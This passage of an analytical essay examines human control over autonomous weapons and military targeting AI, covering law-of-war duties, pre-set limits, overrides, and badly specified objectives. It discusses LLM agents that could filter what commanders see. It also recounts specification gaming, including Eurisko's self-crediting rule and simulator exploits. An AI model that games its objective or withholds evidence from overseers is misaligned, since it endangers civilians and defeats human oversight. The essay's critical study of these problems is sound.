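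Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, denies that any of this requires a human. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis, which machines may one day carry out as well as people or better. He adds that states disagree too much for anyone to claim that the law already requires human judgement. He also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as a product of its history.

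Article 36's reply does not depend on how good machines become. A weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is carrying out a process, not applying the law. A commander takes that process into account when judging whether the attack is legal. The legal duties fall on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its earlier paper, Article 36 also argued that the rules draw their force from people who choose to comply when they could do otherwise, and develop as people argue over hard cases. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) likewise opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than humans do.

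The reply shows that a person must make the legal judgement, but not that the person must make it before each strike. The ICRC places the judgement at activation, when the user must be satisfied that every strike the system might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Article 36 calls for a new judgement before a machine moves from one attack to the next, but accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several targets. Whether the corps commander had to make one judgement or several hundred therefore depends partly on how much fighting counts as a single attack.

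Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the meaning of "attack". If ten hours of strikes count as one attack, a lawyer could approve them all based on their combined expected results, even though dozens of them would be unlawful on their own. This is a good reason to define an attack narrowly, even if Jensen is right about what machines will be able to do.

### Responsibility

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument about such gaps in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers for a choice they could not predict, or the commander for a choice she did not make, and that nobody could meaningfully punish the machine.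 Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths, he concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

The usual objection is that commanders stay liable for what autonomous weapons do. Mark Roorda argued that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough, because commanders who follow them will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons will behave as intended, and a commander who ignores the procedures is to blame for the result.

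Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from a distance in time and space, but doubt that commanders could meet the demands of doing so. They draw on Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Holding her liable for what she had no chance to understand allows someone to be punished but does little to prevent the deaths. Criminal courts also usually require proof of knowledge and intention.

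The objection still seriously weakens Sparrow's claim, because better testing and training can narrow the gap. The remaining argument supports an override more than it supports approval of each strike. At hour ten the corps commander has the casualty reports and a working switch, so she is answerable for letting the system continue. Without the switch, one would have to look for someone responsible among those who started or built the system.

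Adding a person to the process can even blur responsibility. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) repeats Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that an operator who overrides the software takes the personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

### Dignity

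The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that nobody should die because sensor readings matched a profile. In their view, taking a life requires a human being to consider whether to take it, which a machine cannot do. This objection would hold even if targeting were perfect and liability clear.

Critics reply that artillery has long killed people in much the same way. A gun crew 20 kilometres away fires at coordinates and never sees the person the shell hits. It is hard to see how that person died with more dignity than someone a drone selected.

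A defender can answer that dignity concerns how people treat one another, whatever the death is like. A court that sentenced prisoners by lottery would wrong them even if each received the sentence a judge would have given. Like a judge, whoever chose the gun crew's target had reasons for choosing it at that hour and could have refused. This answer works for a carefully chosen target but less well for a barrage against a whole wood, and a consistent defender would have to condemn much ordinary shelling too.

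The argument would also require human decisions even if machines made half as many mistakes as people. More people would then die for the sake of how the choice was made, and those at risk might prefer the machine. The argument gives no reason to hold fire against an incoming missile, and it applies poorly to the residents of the flats, because they died as a side effect of strikes on vehicles and no person or machine had selected them. It applies best to weapons that target people. The ICRC wants to ban those weapons and has ethical objections to them, but its legal case rests on the point that a target profile is unlikely to recognise when someone is surrendering or wounded.

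### Political authority over escalation

Suppose the system in the river town calculates that it could raise the chance of victory to 95 percent by destroying a fuel depot across the border, in a country that is not at war. The corps commander has no authority to order that strike, and so cannot delegate that authority to the system. A government decides whom its country fights, because it has to answer for that choice to its citizens and to other states. The law on resort to force also requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, and whether it is depends on the facts at the time.

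Ministers who authorize a strike across the border in advance, by telling the system which conditions would justify it, are approving a situation as someone described it to them. The real one may differ in a way that would have changed their minds. A mistake at this level could start a war. Amoroso and colleagues raise the case of a state that sincerely but wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and responds with force. Lawyers have barely examined whether such a mistake could justify the response.

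Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders more time to decide on a nuclear response, as some officials hope it will by processing warning data quickly. Even a very accurate detector may occasionally report missiles that do not exist, make errors that a person would not, and be unable to show why it raised the alarm, so staff have to check its warnings. If the software saves three minutes and the checking takes five, the president has two fewer minutes to decide. This argument is a reason to test whether AI would give leaders more time, but Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements to prove that it wouldn't.

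Reserving escalation decisions for political leaders also slows operations little in most wars, because there are few such decisions. A government can insist on making them itself without slowing its air-defence batteries.

### Article 57(2)(b): the duty to cancel or suspend

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, contains the rule closest to a duty to override. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The advocacy group Article 36 infers from this rule that there should be a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack. If the treaty strictly requires that capacity during every attack, a weapon with no override is unlawful regardless of its target.

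The use of ordinary weapons counts against that strict reading. Nobody can recall artillery shells once they are fired, but armies have kept firing them since 1977, and lawyers have not generally treated this as a violation. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty covers only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Under the rule in a 2005 Red Cross study of customary law, parties must similarly do "everything feasible" to stop such an attack. On this narrower reading, Article 57(2)(b) requires people to use an override they have, but any duty to build one must come from another source.

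A duty to keep a human override could come from the precautions required before an attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care for civilians and all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. Little usually changes in the perhaps 40 seconds when a shell is beyond recall. But if a system runs for ten hours without a link, families may come home, ambulances may arrive and enemy troops may leave. An army that could have kept a link but chose not to has made itself unable to act on what it learns. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies similar reasoning to speed, arguing that a force cannot use lack of time as an excuse if its own choice of method left too little time for checking. It would be inconsistent to accept that argument but excuse a force that had removed its own means of stopping the system.

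How long the duty to suspend an attack lasts depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC holds that every engagement by an autonomous weapon is an attack that starts at activation, so the duty would apply for the whole ten hours. If the attack started only when the system picked a vehicle, the duty would last a few seconds. Yet the ICRC also wants a new treaty to require timely intervention and deactivation, and the advocacy group Article 36 does not think existing law is enough. Both may want to make an existing duty explicit, but their positions fit poorly with the claim that Article 57(2)(b) already plainly requires a working override.

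The phrase "becomes apparent" leaves another gap, since nothing becomes apparent to staff who are not watching. Under Jensen's general view of Article 57, the machine could do the watching. A drone that turned away on detecting a school bus would arguably have cancelled its attack, but it could respond only to changes it could recognise. On balance, Article 57(2)(b) does not outlaw every weapon that lacks an override. Together with the other duties in Article 57, however, it makes the lack of an override hard to justify in a long-running system near civilians if the system's owners could have provided one.

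The corps commander's position is simpler, because she has an override. If she learns that the vehicles are civilian, she must stop the strikes on them. If they are military, she must judge whether the deaths still to come would be excessive. At hour ten she doesn't know whether the vehicles are civilian or whether the deaths would be excessive, and a suspicion may not be enough to make either "apparent", as the rule requires. But the rule provides for suspending an attack as well as cancelling it, so she could halt strikes in the town centre for an hour while her staff study the footage.

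More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined. Article 57(2)(b) therefore does not bind the American or Israeli armed forces as a treaty rule, although both are prominent users of software that recommends targets. If the duty is also customary law, as the Red Cross study maintains, they must still do what is feasible to comply with it.

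### Extending control to systems that only recommend

Amoroso and colleagues argue that the standard should extend to decision-support systems, because a person's approval of each strike can be a formality even when it seems to satisfy the legal adviser. They distinguish two causes of time shortage. In nuclear warning, the shortage is inherent because the missile's flight time sets the limit. In other cases, commanders create it by expecting staff to keep up with the software.

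Their example of a shortage that commanders created is Israel's bombing of Gaza, as the magazines +972 and Local Call reported it in 2023 and 2024. According to anonymous sources in those reports, automation raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and superiors judged staff by how many they produced. One source who worked with Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male. Lavender's reported error rate was about 10 percent. Israel describes its targeting very differently.

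If the reports are accurate, the shortage of time was largely a choice. Lavender reportedly marked tens of thousands of people. Reviewing 30,000 names takes about 170 hours at 20 seconds each, or 5,000 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish the longer review in ten days. Ten minutes may still be too little to establish who someone is, but a large army could have assigned that many analysts.

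Amoroso and colleagues also conclude that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of hitting people it had no right to attack, and so broke the rules on distinction and proportionality. The error rate alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because people choosing targets by hand make mistakes too, and the law requires feasible checks, not perfection. The 20 seconds are stronger evidence, because they suggest that staff left out checks they could feasibly have made.

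For extended control, Amoroso and colleagues require that the people deciding can assess whether the system's reading of the situation is true, form a considered judgement of its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter what it offers. They propose three measures:

- Designers should build interfaces around human limits, slow the process down where the stakes are high, and flag moments when users are likely to rely too much on the machine.
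- Armed forces should define who is responsible for what, from design to use.
- Training should teach staff to doubt the system's output, as well as how to operate it. This is meant to counter automation bias.

They would prefer a treaty to impose these measures but would accept having them in military manuals. The first measure is the hardest to get armies to accept, because they buy the software for its speed. It is easiest to justify when the target is a building or a named person, because a delay then does little harm, but it would not help a crew facing 60 drones.

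### What the ICRC and the campaigners ask for

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention after activation. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and missiles, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale, and would require that people supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

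The treaty would let a supervised gun keep shooting down rockets as long as a person could veto its shots, so it would not require a human decision at each lethal step. It would ban the system in the river town, which operates among civilians.

Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, now addresses systems that recommend targets, which the ICRC's position paper does not cover. The campaign has called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and for states to disclose at once what part AI plays in their use of force. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, has joined this call. The moratorium would last until states can ensure, among other things, that people make deliberate and informed decisions and that the systems' speed and scale do not exceed what users can mentally handle.

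Human Rights Watch also makes its own requests, including common practices for testing military AI and accessible remedies for people harmed by it. Separately, it is seeking the binding treaty on autonomous weapons that states failed to agree on in Geneva.

Taken literally, the moratorium goes further than the ICRC's treaty, because it would also stop systems that send every recommendation to a human analyst. Its scope depends largely on how the word "basis" is read. If Ukraine's Avengers platform picks out a tank on a video feed and an analyst studies the footage for five minutes before approving a strike, the basis could be the software's detection or the analyst's judgement. An army that wanted to keep its software would say it was the analyst's judgement, and checking that claim would require a record of how long analysts spend on each target and how often they refuse one.

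## The case for limits set before the system starts

One source said he spent 20 seconds on a name when using Lavender. An analyst working that quickly decides little by approving a strike, and supporters of limits set in advance think such an approval comes too late to matter. By the time a target reaches the screen, engineers have chosen the software's training data, a commander has chosen where it may operate, and the software has discarded everything it ranked lower. These supporters would put most of the human judgement into the earlier choices and expect less of the person who approves the strike.

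### Developers, commanders and operators

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that human control over a weapon extends across its whole life. Developers choose the training data, and unrepresentative data can make a system repeatedly misidentify the same kind of object. They also design the screen, which can overload operators or steer them towards one answer. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, which requires examining its design.

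Commanders decide whether to use the system, where, against what and for how long. Operators guide, watch and stop it. In some ways they have the least control, because they get tired and the system may work faster than they can follow.

The article argues that limits a commander sets in advance can achieve more than a last-minute intervention. That is plausible, given what the Patriot crews failed to stop in 2003, but the article supports it only with reasoning about people and machines, not a measured comparison. It also says that commanders don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet, as long as they understand the weapon's risks. But armies have long measured how far shells scatter, and there may be no equivalent figures to give a commander for a new targeting system facing an enemy who adapts.

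### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known policy of this kind is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. American officials read its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" broadly, as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could therefore satisfy the directive by setting sound limits, without approving any individual strike.

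Besides limits on time and area, the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who takes countermeasures. If a system's way of operating changes, for example because it has kept learning, testers must evaluate it again. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. Senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

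The directive does not define the "appropriate" level of judgement. According to Just Security, the United States told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the context. The directive also sets no maximum area or running time. It requires only that these match what commanders and operators intend, so an officer who intended ten hours of strikes across a whole town would comply.

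The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the update by 3 September and a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a summary of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. The White House also promised a classified annex to its memorandum, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

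The memorandum also bars companies from being able to disable an AI system that troops depend on. Developers can therefore build limits into a system, but they can't keep the ability to shut it off themselves. The memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI, along with its associated guidance. That probably ended the White House rule on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, unless newer guidance repeats it.

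The early judgement may not happen in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements did not follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts by February.

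Ten projects are weak evidence about 300. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most of the teams had at least begun to follow the guidelines. Still, an army that doesn't monitor a system after deployment is unlikely to learn that it set the limits badly.

### Why the United States rejects a fixed standard

At the UN talks in March 2025 and March 2026, American representatives said that existing law does not require a fixed standard of human control, and that such a standard could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published at the US Military Academy, sets out their reasons:

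- The law of war already demands human judgement where it matters, in telling combatants from civilians, weighing expected harm and taking precautions.
- No single threshold fits every weapon. A counter-drone system under heavy attack may need less human input from moment to moment than a loitering munition over a city.
- A fixed rule would handicap a force against enemies who accept no such rule.
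- Too much attention to technical control over machines can obscure the fact that commanders and operators answer for the result.

In March 2026 the delegation refused the term "human control" altogether and offered "good faith human judgement and care" in its place.

The point about variety is the most persuasive of these. A crew with seconds to shoot down a rocket and an analyst with a list of names should not work under the same rule. But this is an argument only against a single rule for every use. States could agree on different minimums for different uses, and the Lieber Institute article itself recommends minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions. It warns that the flexible standard could become a formality without them.

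The "good faith" wording is harder to defend because it describes a commander's state of mind and leaves out what she can do. A commander who honestly believed her system was accurate could arguably meet the standard with no means of stopping it, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

American conduct in September's drafting session also fits awkwardly with a policy of setting limits in advance. Adevărul reports that after about 15 hours of American and Russian pressure, the draft lost a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Someone who trusts limits set in advance could accept that loss. But the draft also lost a requirement that the weapons function predictably, and a commander can't choose sensible limits for a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict.

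A later American statement is just as ambiguous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI's decision alone. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, points out that Washington has not explained whether approving the whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If approving the whole operation is enough, the corps commander in the river town had met the requirement before any shots were fired.

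### Six limits for the river town

Suppose the commander had set limits the evening before the attack. Suppose also that the system ordered about 40 strikes an hour, and that the death toll was 15 after two hours and then rose steadily by about 23 an hour, reaching 200 at hour ten.

She could limit the **type of target**, for instance to armoured vehicles. The Pentagon's rules for semi-autonomous weapons go further and confine them to targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security suggests that "any armored vehicle" may be too broad to qualify, although the rules don't specify how narrow a group must be. This limit might have saved nobody in the river town. Software that mistakes civilian vans for troop carriers will treat them as permitted targets, and the limit also allows every strike on military vehicles parked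 beneath occupied flats.

A limit on **area** would have worked in both situations. Closing the town centre requires the system only to locate the target, though jammed satellite navigation could make even that unreliable. The enemy may also notice the boundary and park inside it. If the boundary had been set the evening before, the system could have planned around it from the start, and the loss might have been smaller than the 20 points estimated at hour ten.

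A limit on **duration** restricts how long the system can act on what the commander knew when she started it. A sensible limit depends on how fast conditions in the area change, so it might be an hour for a town with traffic in the streets and much longer for an empty stretch of sea. A 24-hour limit would have made no difference here at hour ten.

Time limits also weaken as machines get faster, since a system that works twice as fast makes twice as many strikes in the same hour. A cap on the **number of engagements** avoids this. With a cap of 60 strikes before each review, the system would have halted after an hour and a half, when nothing looked wrong, and again at hour three. By the second halt, about 38 people would have died, more than her staff had expected for the whole operation. But a small drone strike and a heavy artillery salvo would each count as one engagement, so she would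 need a separate cap for each kind of weapon. In air defence, a cap could be disastrous because an attacker could use it up with cheap decoys.

With **expiry**, the system's authority lapses unless a person renews it. If it lapsed every two hours, the commander would have faced a renewal at hour four with about 61 people dead, twice the expected total. Between renewals she has a veto, but at each renewal the consent rule applies. She would make four such decisions before hour ten and could spend half an hour on each, whereas approving every strike would take some 400 decisions. Renewal can become a habit too, so one safeguard would be to require a more senior officer's approval whenever the death toll has passed the forecast.

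The last limit is a **return to a safe state when the link is lost**. For a single drone, that could mean flying home or landing away from people. For the system in the river town, it could mean ordering no new strikes. Similarly, under the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost contact could attack only targets an operator had already selected. An air-defence battery has no equally safe state, because ceasing fire exposes the city beneath it. The rule also gives the enemy a reason to jam the link. The commander could let the system continue for 15 minutes without contact, which would force the enemy to jam for longer but also allow about ten more strikes that nobody could stop.

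A clock, a map and a counter can enforce the limits on time, area and number, so these limits do not depend on the software recognising anything correctly. At around 40 or 60 deaths, when most of the 200 were still alive, they would have made the commander ask why so many people were dying, though they would not have shown her the reason.

### Synthesized Command and Control

Fixed limits define where a system must stop, but not how it should behave before it reaches them. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), by two researchers at the US National Defense University, proposes building the commander's intent into the software so that it guides everything the software does. They call the usual answer, human approval before any lethal force, "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person reviews the decision, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked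 targets in ways that leave few real options. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive.

The model describes a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f is how quickly each part of the behaviour changes. Low frequencies represent things that should stay stable, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, while high frequencies represent quick reactions to events on the ground. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the conditions and the acceptable risk, and the result, S(f), is what the system does. In the river town, the aim of taking the town by morning would be at the low end, and sending a drone after a vehicle that has just moved would be at the high end. A commander worried about mistakes could reduce the weight on high frequencies, which would make the system slower to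 act on fresh sightings.

The article's diagnosis is better than its mathematics, and its proposal is still a sketch. How fast a behaviour changes is a poor guide to whether it is permissible. A system that shelled the same occupied block of flats every ten minutes all night would behave steadily, so a filter against rapid changes could let it through. The model's separate constraints would have to prevent this, but the article does not show how to write them. It also reports no trial, and its diagram caption uses S(f) for supervisory constraints rather than the system's behaviour.

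Setting limits before the system starts would also place more responsibility on the people who write and check them, because it moves the judgement earlier. That would be fair only if those people had the time and authority to do the job.

A few weeks earlier, the same researchers had published a more cautious version, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). It kept mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, along with decision logs that others can audit. They considered passive monitoring insufficient and wanted people more deeply involved where the risk is high. This version handles the fuel depot across the border better, since the system would have to stop for human approval before striking it, but only if someone had listed crossing a border as a threshold.

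### Orders that the software interprets

Dependence on a list is a weakness of any limit written beforehand. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if they broke the law in doing so.

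A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. Under a strict limit the swarm returns and the tanks survive, while under a loose one it searches a large area for anything that looks like a tank. An officer can write a rule for scattered formations once she has thought of them, but that rule may not cover tanks in a column of refugees.

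People have always interpreted orders to fill the gaps in them. Software built on large language models can now do some of this too, which the philosopher Jovana Davidovic regards as the greater danger. Her paper *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) discusses agents that combine a language model with memory and outside tools. Such an agent can task sensors on its own initiative, interpret conflicting reports, break a broad goal into smaller ones, and use stored information about its earlier decisions.

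An agent ordered to defeat the force holding a town would have to decide whether a withdrawing unit still counts as holding it. The agent might also decide which drone footage to trust and which reports the commander sees. Davidovic compares such an agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but withholds the video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome by choosing what the prosecutor sees.

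She rejects the reply that people already exercised their judgement during development and testing. An agent reorders its goals and uses its memory as events unfold, so neither the developer's intent nor the commander's is enough to explain a particular result. Monitoring the agent in real time would require another AI system, which someone would also have to monitor.

Human staffs also filter what reaches a commander, sometimes badly, but the commander can question an intelligence officer about what he left out, and the officer can face discipline for it. Davidovic's argument is conceptual, and she does not measure how often agents misread orders. The trend she worries about is real, though. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon calls for agents in work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its Defense Innovation Unit has offered a $100 million prize for systems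 that let people command autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Her own proposals contain part of an answer. She does not expect a ban on such agents to succeed, so she recommends better testing, guardrails and other controls that no language model interprets. An agent has to interpret an order such as "Keep out of the town centre", but separate software could block any weapon release inside a boundary on a map, however the agent read the order. The same software could count strikes and enforce the expiry time. Even if the agent completely misunderstood the order, it could direct no more than 60 strikes before someone had to look, and it could not strike the centre.

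Sixty badly chosen strikes could still kill a great many people, so this limit only contains the problem. Separate software is less able to enforce a limit on target type, because the agent may supply the label that the software checks. Expiry has a similar weakness, because the commander may renew a mistake if she relies on a summary that the agent wrote. The hospital reports and some of the raw drone footage would have to reach her by another route. Tighter limits reduce the harm from a misreading, but they also take away the flexibility that the army bought the agent for.

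The protection also varies with the level of decision. Narrow limits suit single weapons and systems that recommend targets, because strikes are easy to count and places are easy to mark. They suit systems that plan campaigns less well, because a plan that expires after two days may leave brigades stranded halfway along a road. In nuclear decisions, a cap on engagements is useless because one launch is too many. The important limit there is that the system can't launch without a person's consent.

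## What an objective of winning leaves out

Limits such as a closed town centre or a cap on strikes restrict the harm a system can do. Within those limits, the system still picks the plan that scores highest, so what goes into the score matters.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered a future in which learning machines control the launch of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them "would probably see humanity already wiped out". Its makers would have to use war games instead. If the game's rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine could easily find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

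Wiener was thinking of the checkers programs of the 1950s. A simple one scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces captured and freedom of movement, then played the move with the highest score. A more advanced one also went over its past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. The designers of a war-planning machine could give it a weight for civilian lives and let it adjust that weight in the same way. If sparing civilians made the machine lose games, its learning process would reduce the weight, as it was designed to do.

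The designers could protect the weight by keeping it out of the learning process, or put civilian lives into the rules. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener divides a game-playing program's choice into two steps. The program considers only the moves that the rules allow, then picks the one with the most merit. In the terms used here, the rules are constraints and the merit score is the objective function. A consideration that appears in neither has no effect on the move.

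A badly stated purpose does more damage when nobody can interrupt the machine. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for people to step in, he wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". An override gives designers some room to get the objective wrong, because people can still step in after the system starts.

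### Three invented plans

In this invented example, a system has three plans for capturing a port.

| Plan | Probability of victory | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 5,000 |
| B | 0.88 | 200 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 |

A system that maximises only the probability of victory picks A. Compared with B, it gains two percentage points and kills 4,800 more people.

If designers subtract a weight, w, for each expected death, B beats A when

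0.88 − 200w > 0.90 − 5,000w

which is true once w exceeds 0.02 ÷ 4,800, or about 0.000004. C beats B once w exceeds 0.28 ÷ 200, or 0.0014.

| Weight per death (w) | Plan chosen | Deaths the system would accept for one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.000004 | A | More than about 2,400 |
| Between 0.000004 and 0.0014 | B | Between about 7 and 2,400 |
| Above 0.0014 | C | Fewer than about 7 |

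A cap of 300 expected deaths also picks B, because it rules out A, and B is likelier to win than C.

### What the weight, the cap and absolute priority hide

The weight, w, is a judgement about how bad defeat would be. The staff officer's case for letting the system run in the river town depended on L, the harm that defeat would do. If L is measured in deaths, w is 1 ÷ L. At a weight of 0.000004, losing the port counts as about as bad as 240,000 deaths, and at 0.0014 as about as bad as 700. Ministers ought to make that judgement, but the weight looks like a technical setting, and an engineer could type in either value without much thought. A contractor who ships the software with a default value has made the judgement for the ministers.

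A cap is easier to understand, but deaths below the limit don't count against a plan. With a cap of 300, a plan with a 0.881 chance of victory and 299 deaths would beat B, although it would kill 99 more people to raise the chance of victory by a tenth of a percentage point. Using a weight as well as a cap would prevent this. A cap on expected deaths also does little to limit the worst case. A plan with a 95 percent chance of killing nobody and a 5 percent chance of killing 4,000 people has the same average as B, so it also meets the cap. Designers could exclude it by limiting the chance of a very high death toll, if they trusted the system's estimate of rare events.

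It also matters who can waive the limit on civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July of that year, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The threshold may still have discouraged planners from proposing others.

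Giving victory absolute priority means comparing plans by their chance of victory and considering deaths only to break a tie. A plan with a 0.9001 chance of victory and 50,000 deaths would beat Plan A, because any gain in the chance of victory, however small, outweighs any number of deaths. Software that calculates to many decimal places will hardly ever find an exact tie, so deaths will hardly ever affect which plan it ranks first.

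One repair is to treat any two plans within three points of each other as tied and prefer the one with fewer deaths, which is sensible when the estimates are that rough. B would then beat A. But comparing plans in pairs can lead in a circle. A fourth plan with a 0.86 chance of winning and 50 deaths would tie with B and beat it on deaths, yet lose to A, which is four points ahead. Designers can avoid the circle by listing every plan within three points of the best one and choosing the least deadly, which again gives B. Whoever picks three points instead of one or ten is still deciding how much chance of winning to give up for fewer deaths.

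### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to measure their progress by, so they counted enemy dead. Their strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and an officer's career could depend on his unit's figures. Most of the American generals who answered a later survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, said units often inflated the count.

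During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the US Ninth Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead and about 750 captured weapons, or one weapon for every 15 bodies. Officers explained some of the gap by saying that helicopter crews had killed many people at night and nobody had landed to collect weapons. But the Army's inspector general later estimated in a confidential report that civilian casualties might have reached 5,000 to 7,000.

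When a unit killed a farmer and recorded the death as a guerrilla's, its score rose. The body count could therefore reward civilian deaths, which is worse than leaving them out. Even an accurate count would have been a poor guide to victory, since North Vietnam kept replacing its losses and won the war in 1975.

The corps commander in the river town could have the same problem. If her software is mistaking civilian vans for troop carriers, it is probably also recording each burnt-out van as an enemy loss. Its estimate of the chance of victory would rise with every mistake. A weight or cap on civilian deaths would not help, because the software would not be counting these deaths as civilian. The 90 percent estimate is least reliable if the vehicles are civilian, one of the two explanations she most needs to rule out.

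### Eurisko and AlphaDogfight

Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won an American tournament of the space war game Traveller in 1981. Each player designed a fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how most people built about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko ran some 10,000 simulated battles and arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured. It won its first tournament battle, losing 50 ships and destroying 19 of its opponent's 20.

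Eurisko's fleet lost more than twice as many ships as the enemy in that victory, and real ships would have had crews aboard. The tournament rules did not penalise these losses, so avoiding them was not part of Eurisko's objective.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again. According to later retellings, the new rules rewarded a fleet's agility, so the program sank its own damaged ships to stop them slowing the rest. There is some reason to doubt this story, because Johnson's account, written two years after the event, does not mention the sinkings and describes armoured ships where later versions describe defenceless ones. If the story is true, the program broke no rule, because the organisers had not thought to forbid a tactic that a human admiral would find appalling.

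Lenat also found a fault inside Eurisko, which scored each of its working rules for usefulness. One new rule's score kept climbing even though the rule did nothing useful. It looked for the program's most valuable ideas and entered its own name as their creator, much as a unit in Vietnam could improve its figures without getting any closer to winning. Lenat could catch such errors because he read the results each morning and removed mistakes before any real contest. He credited the 1981 win 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko.

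In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged the AlphaDogfight trials, a series of simulated fights between aircraft armed only with guns. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, largely by flying straight at him and firing as the two aircraft closed. American pilots' training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, but in the simulator the program risked only losing a round. The program also had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft would have.

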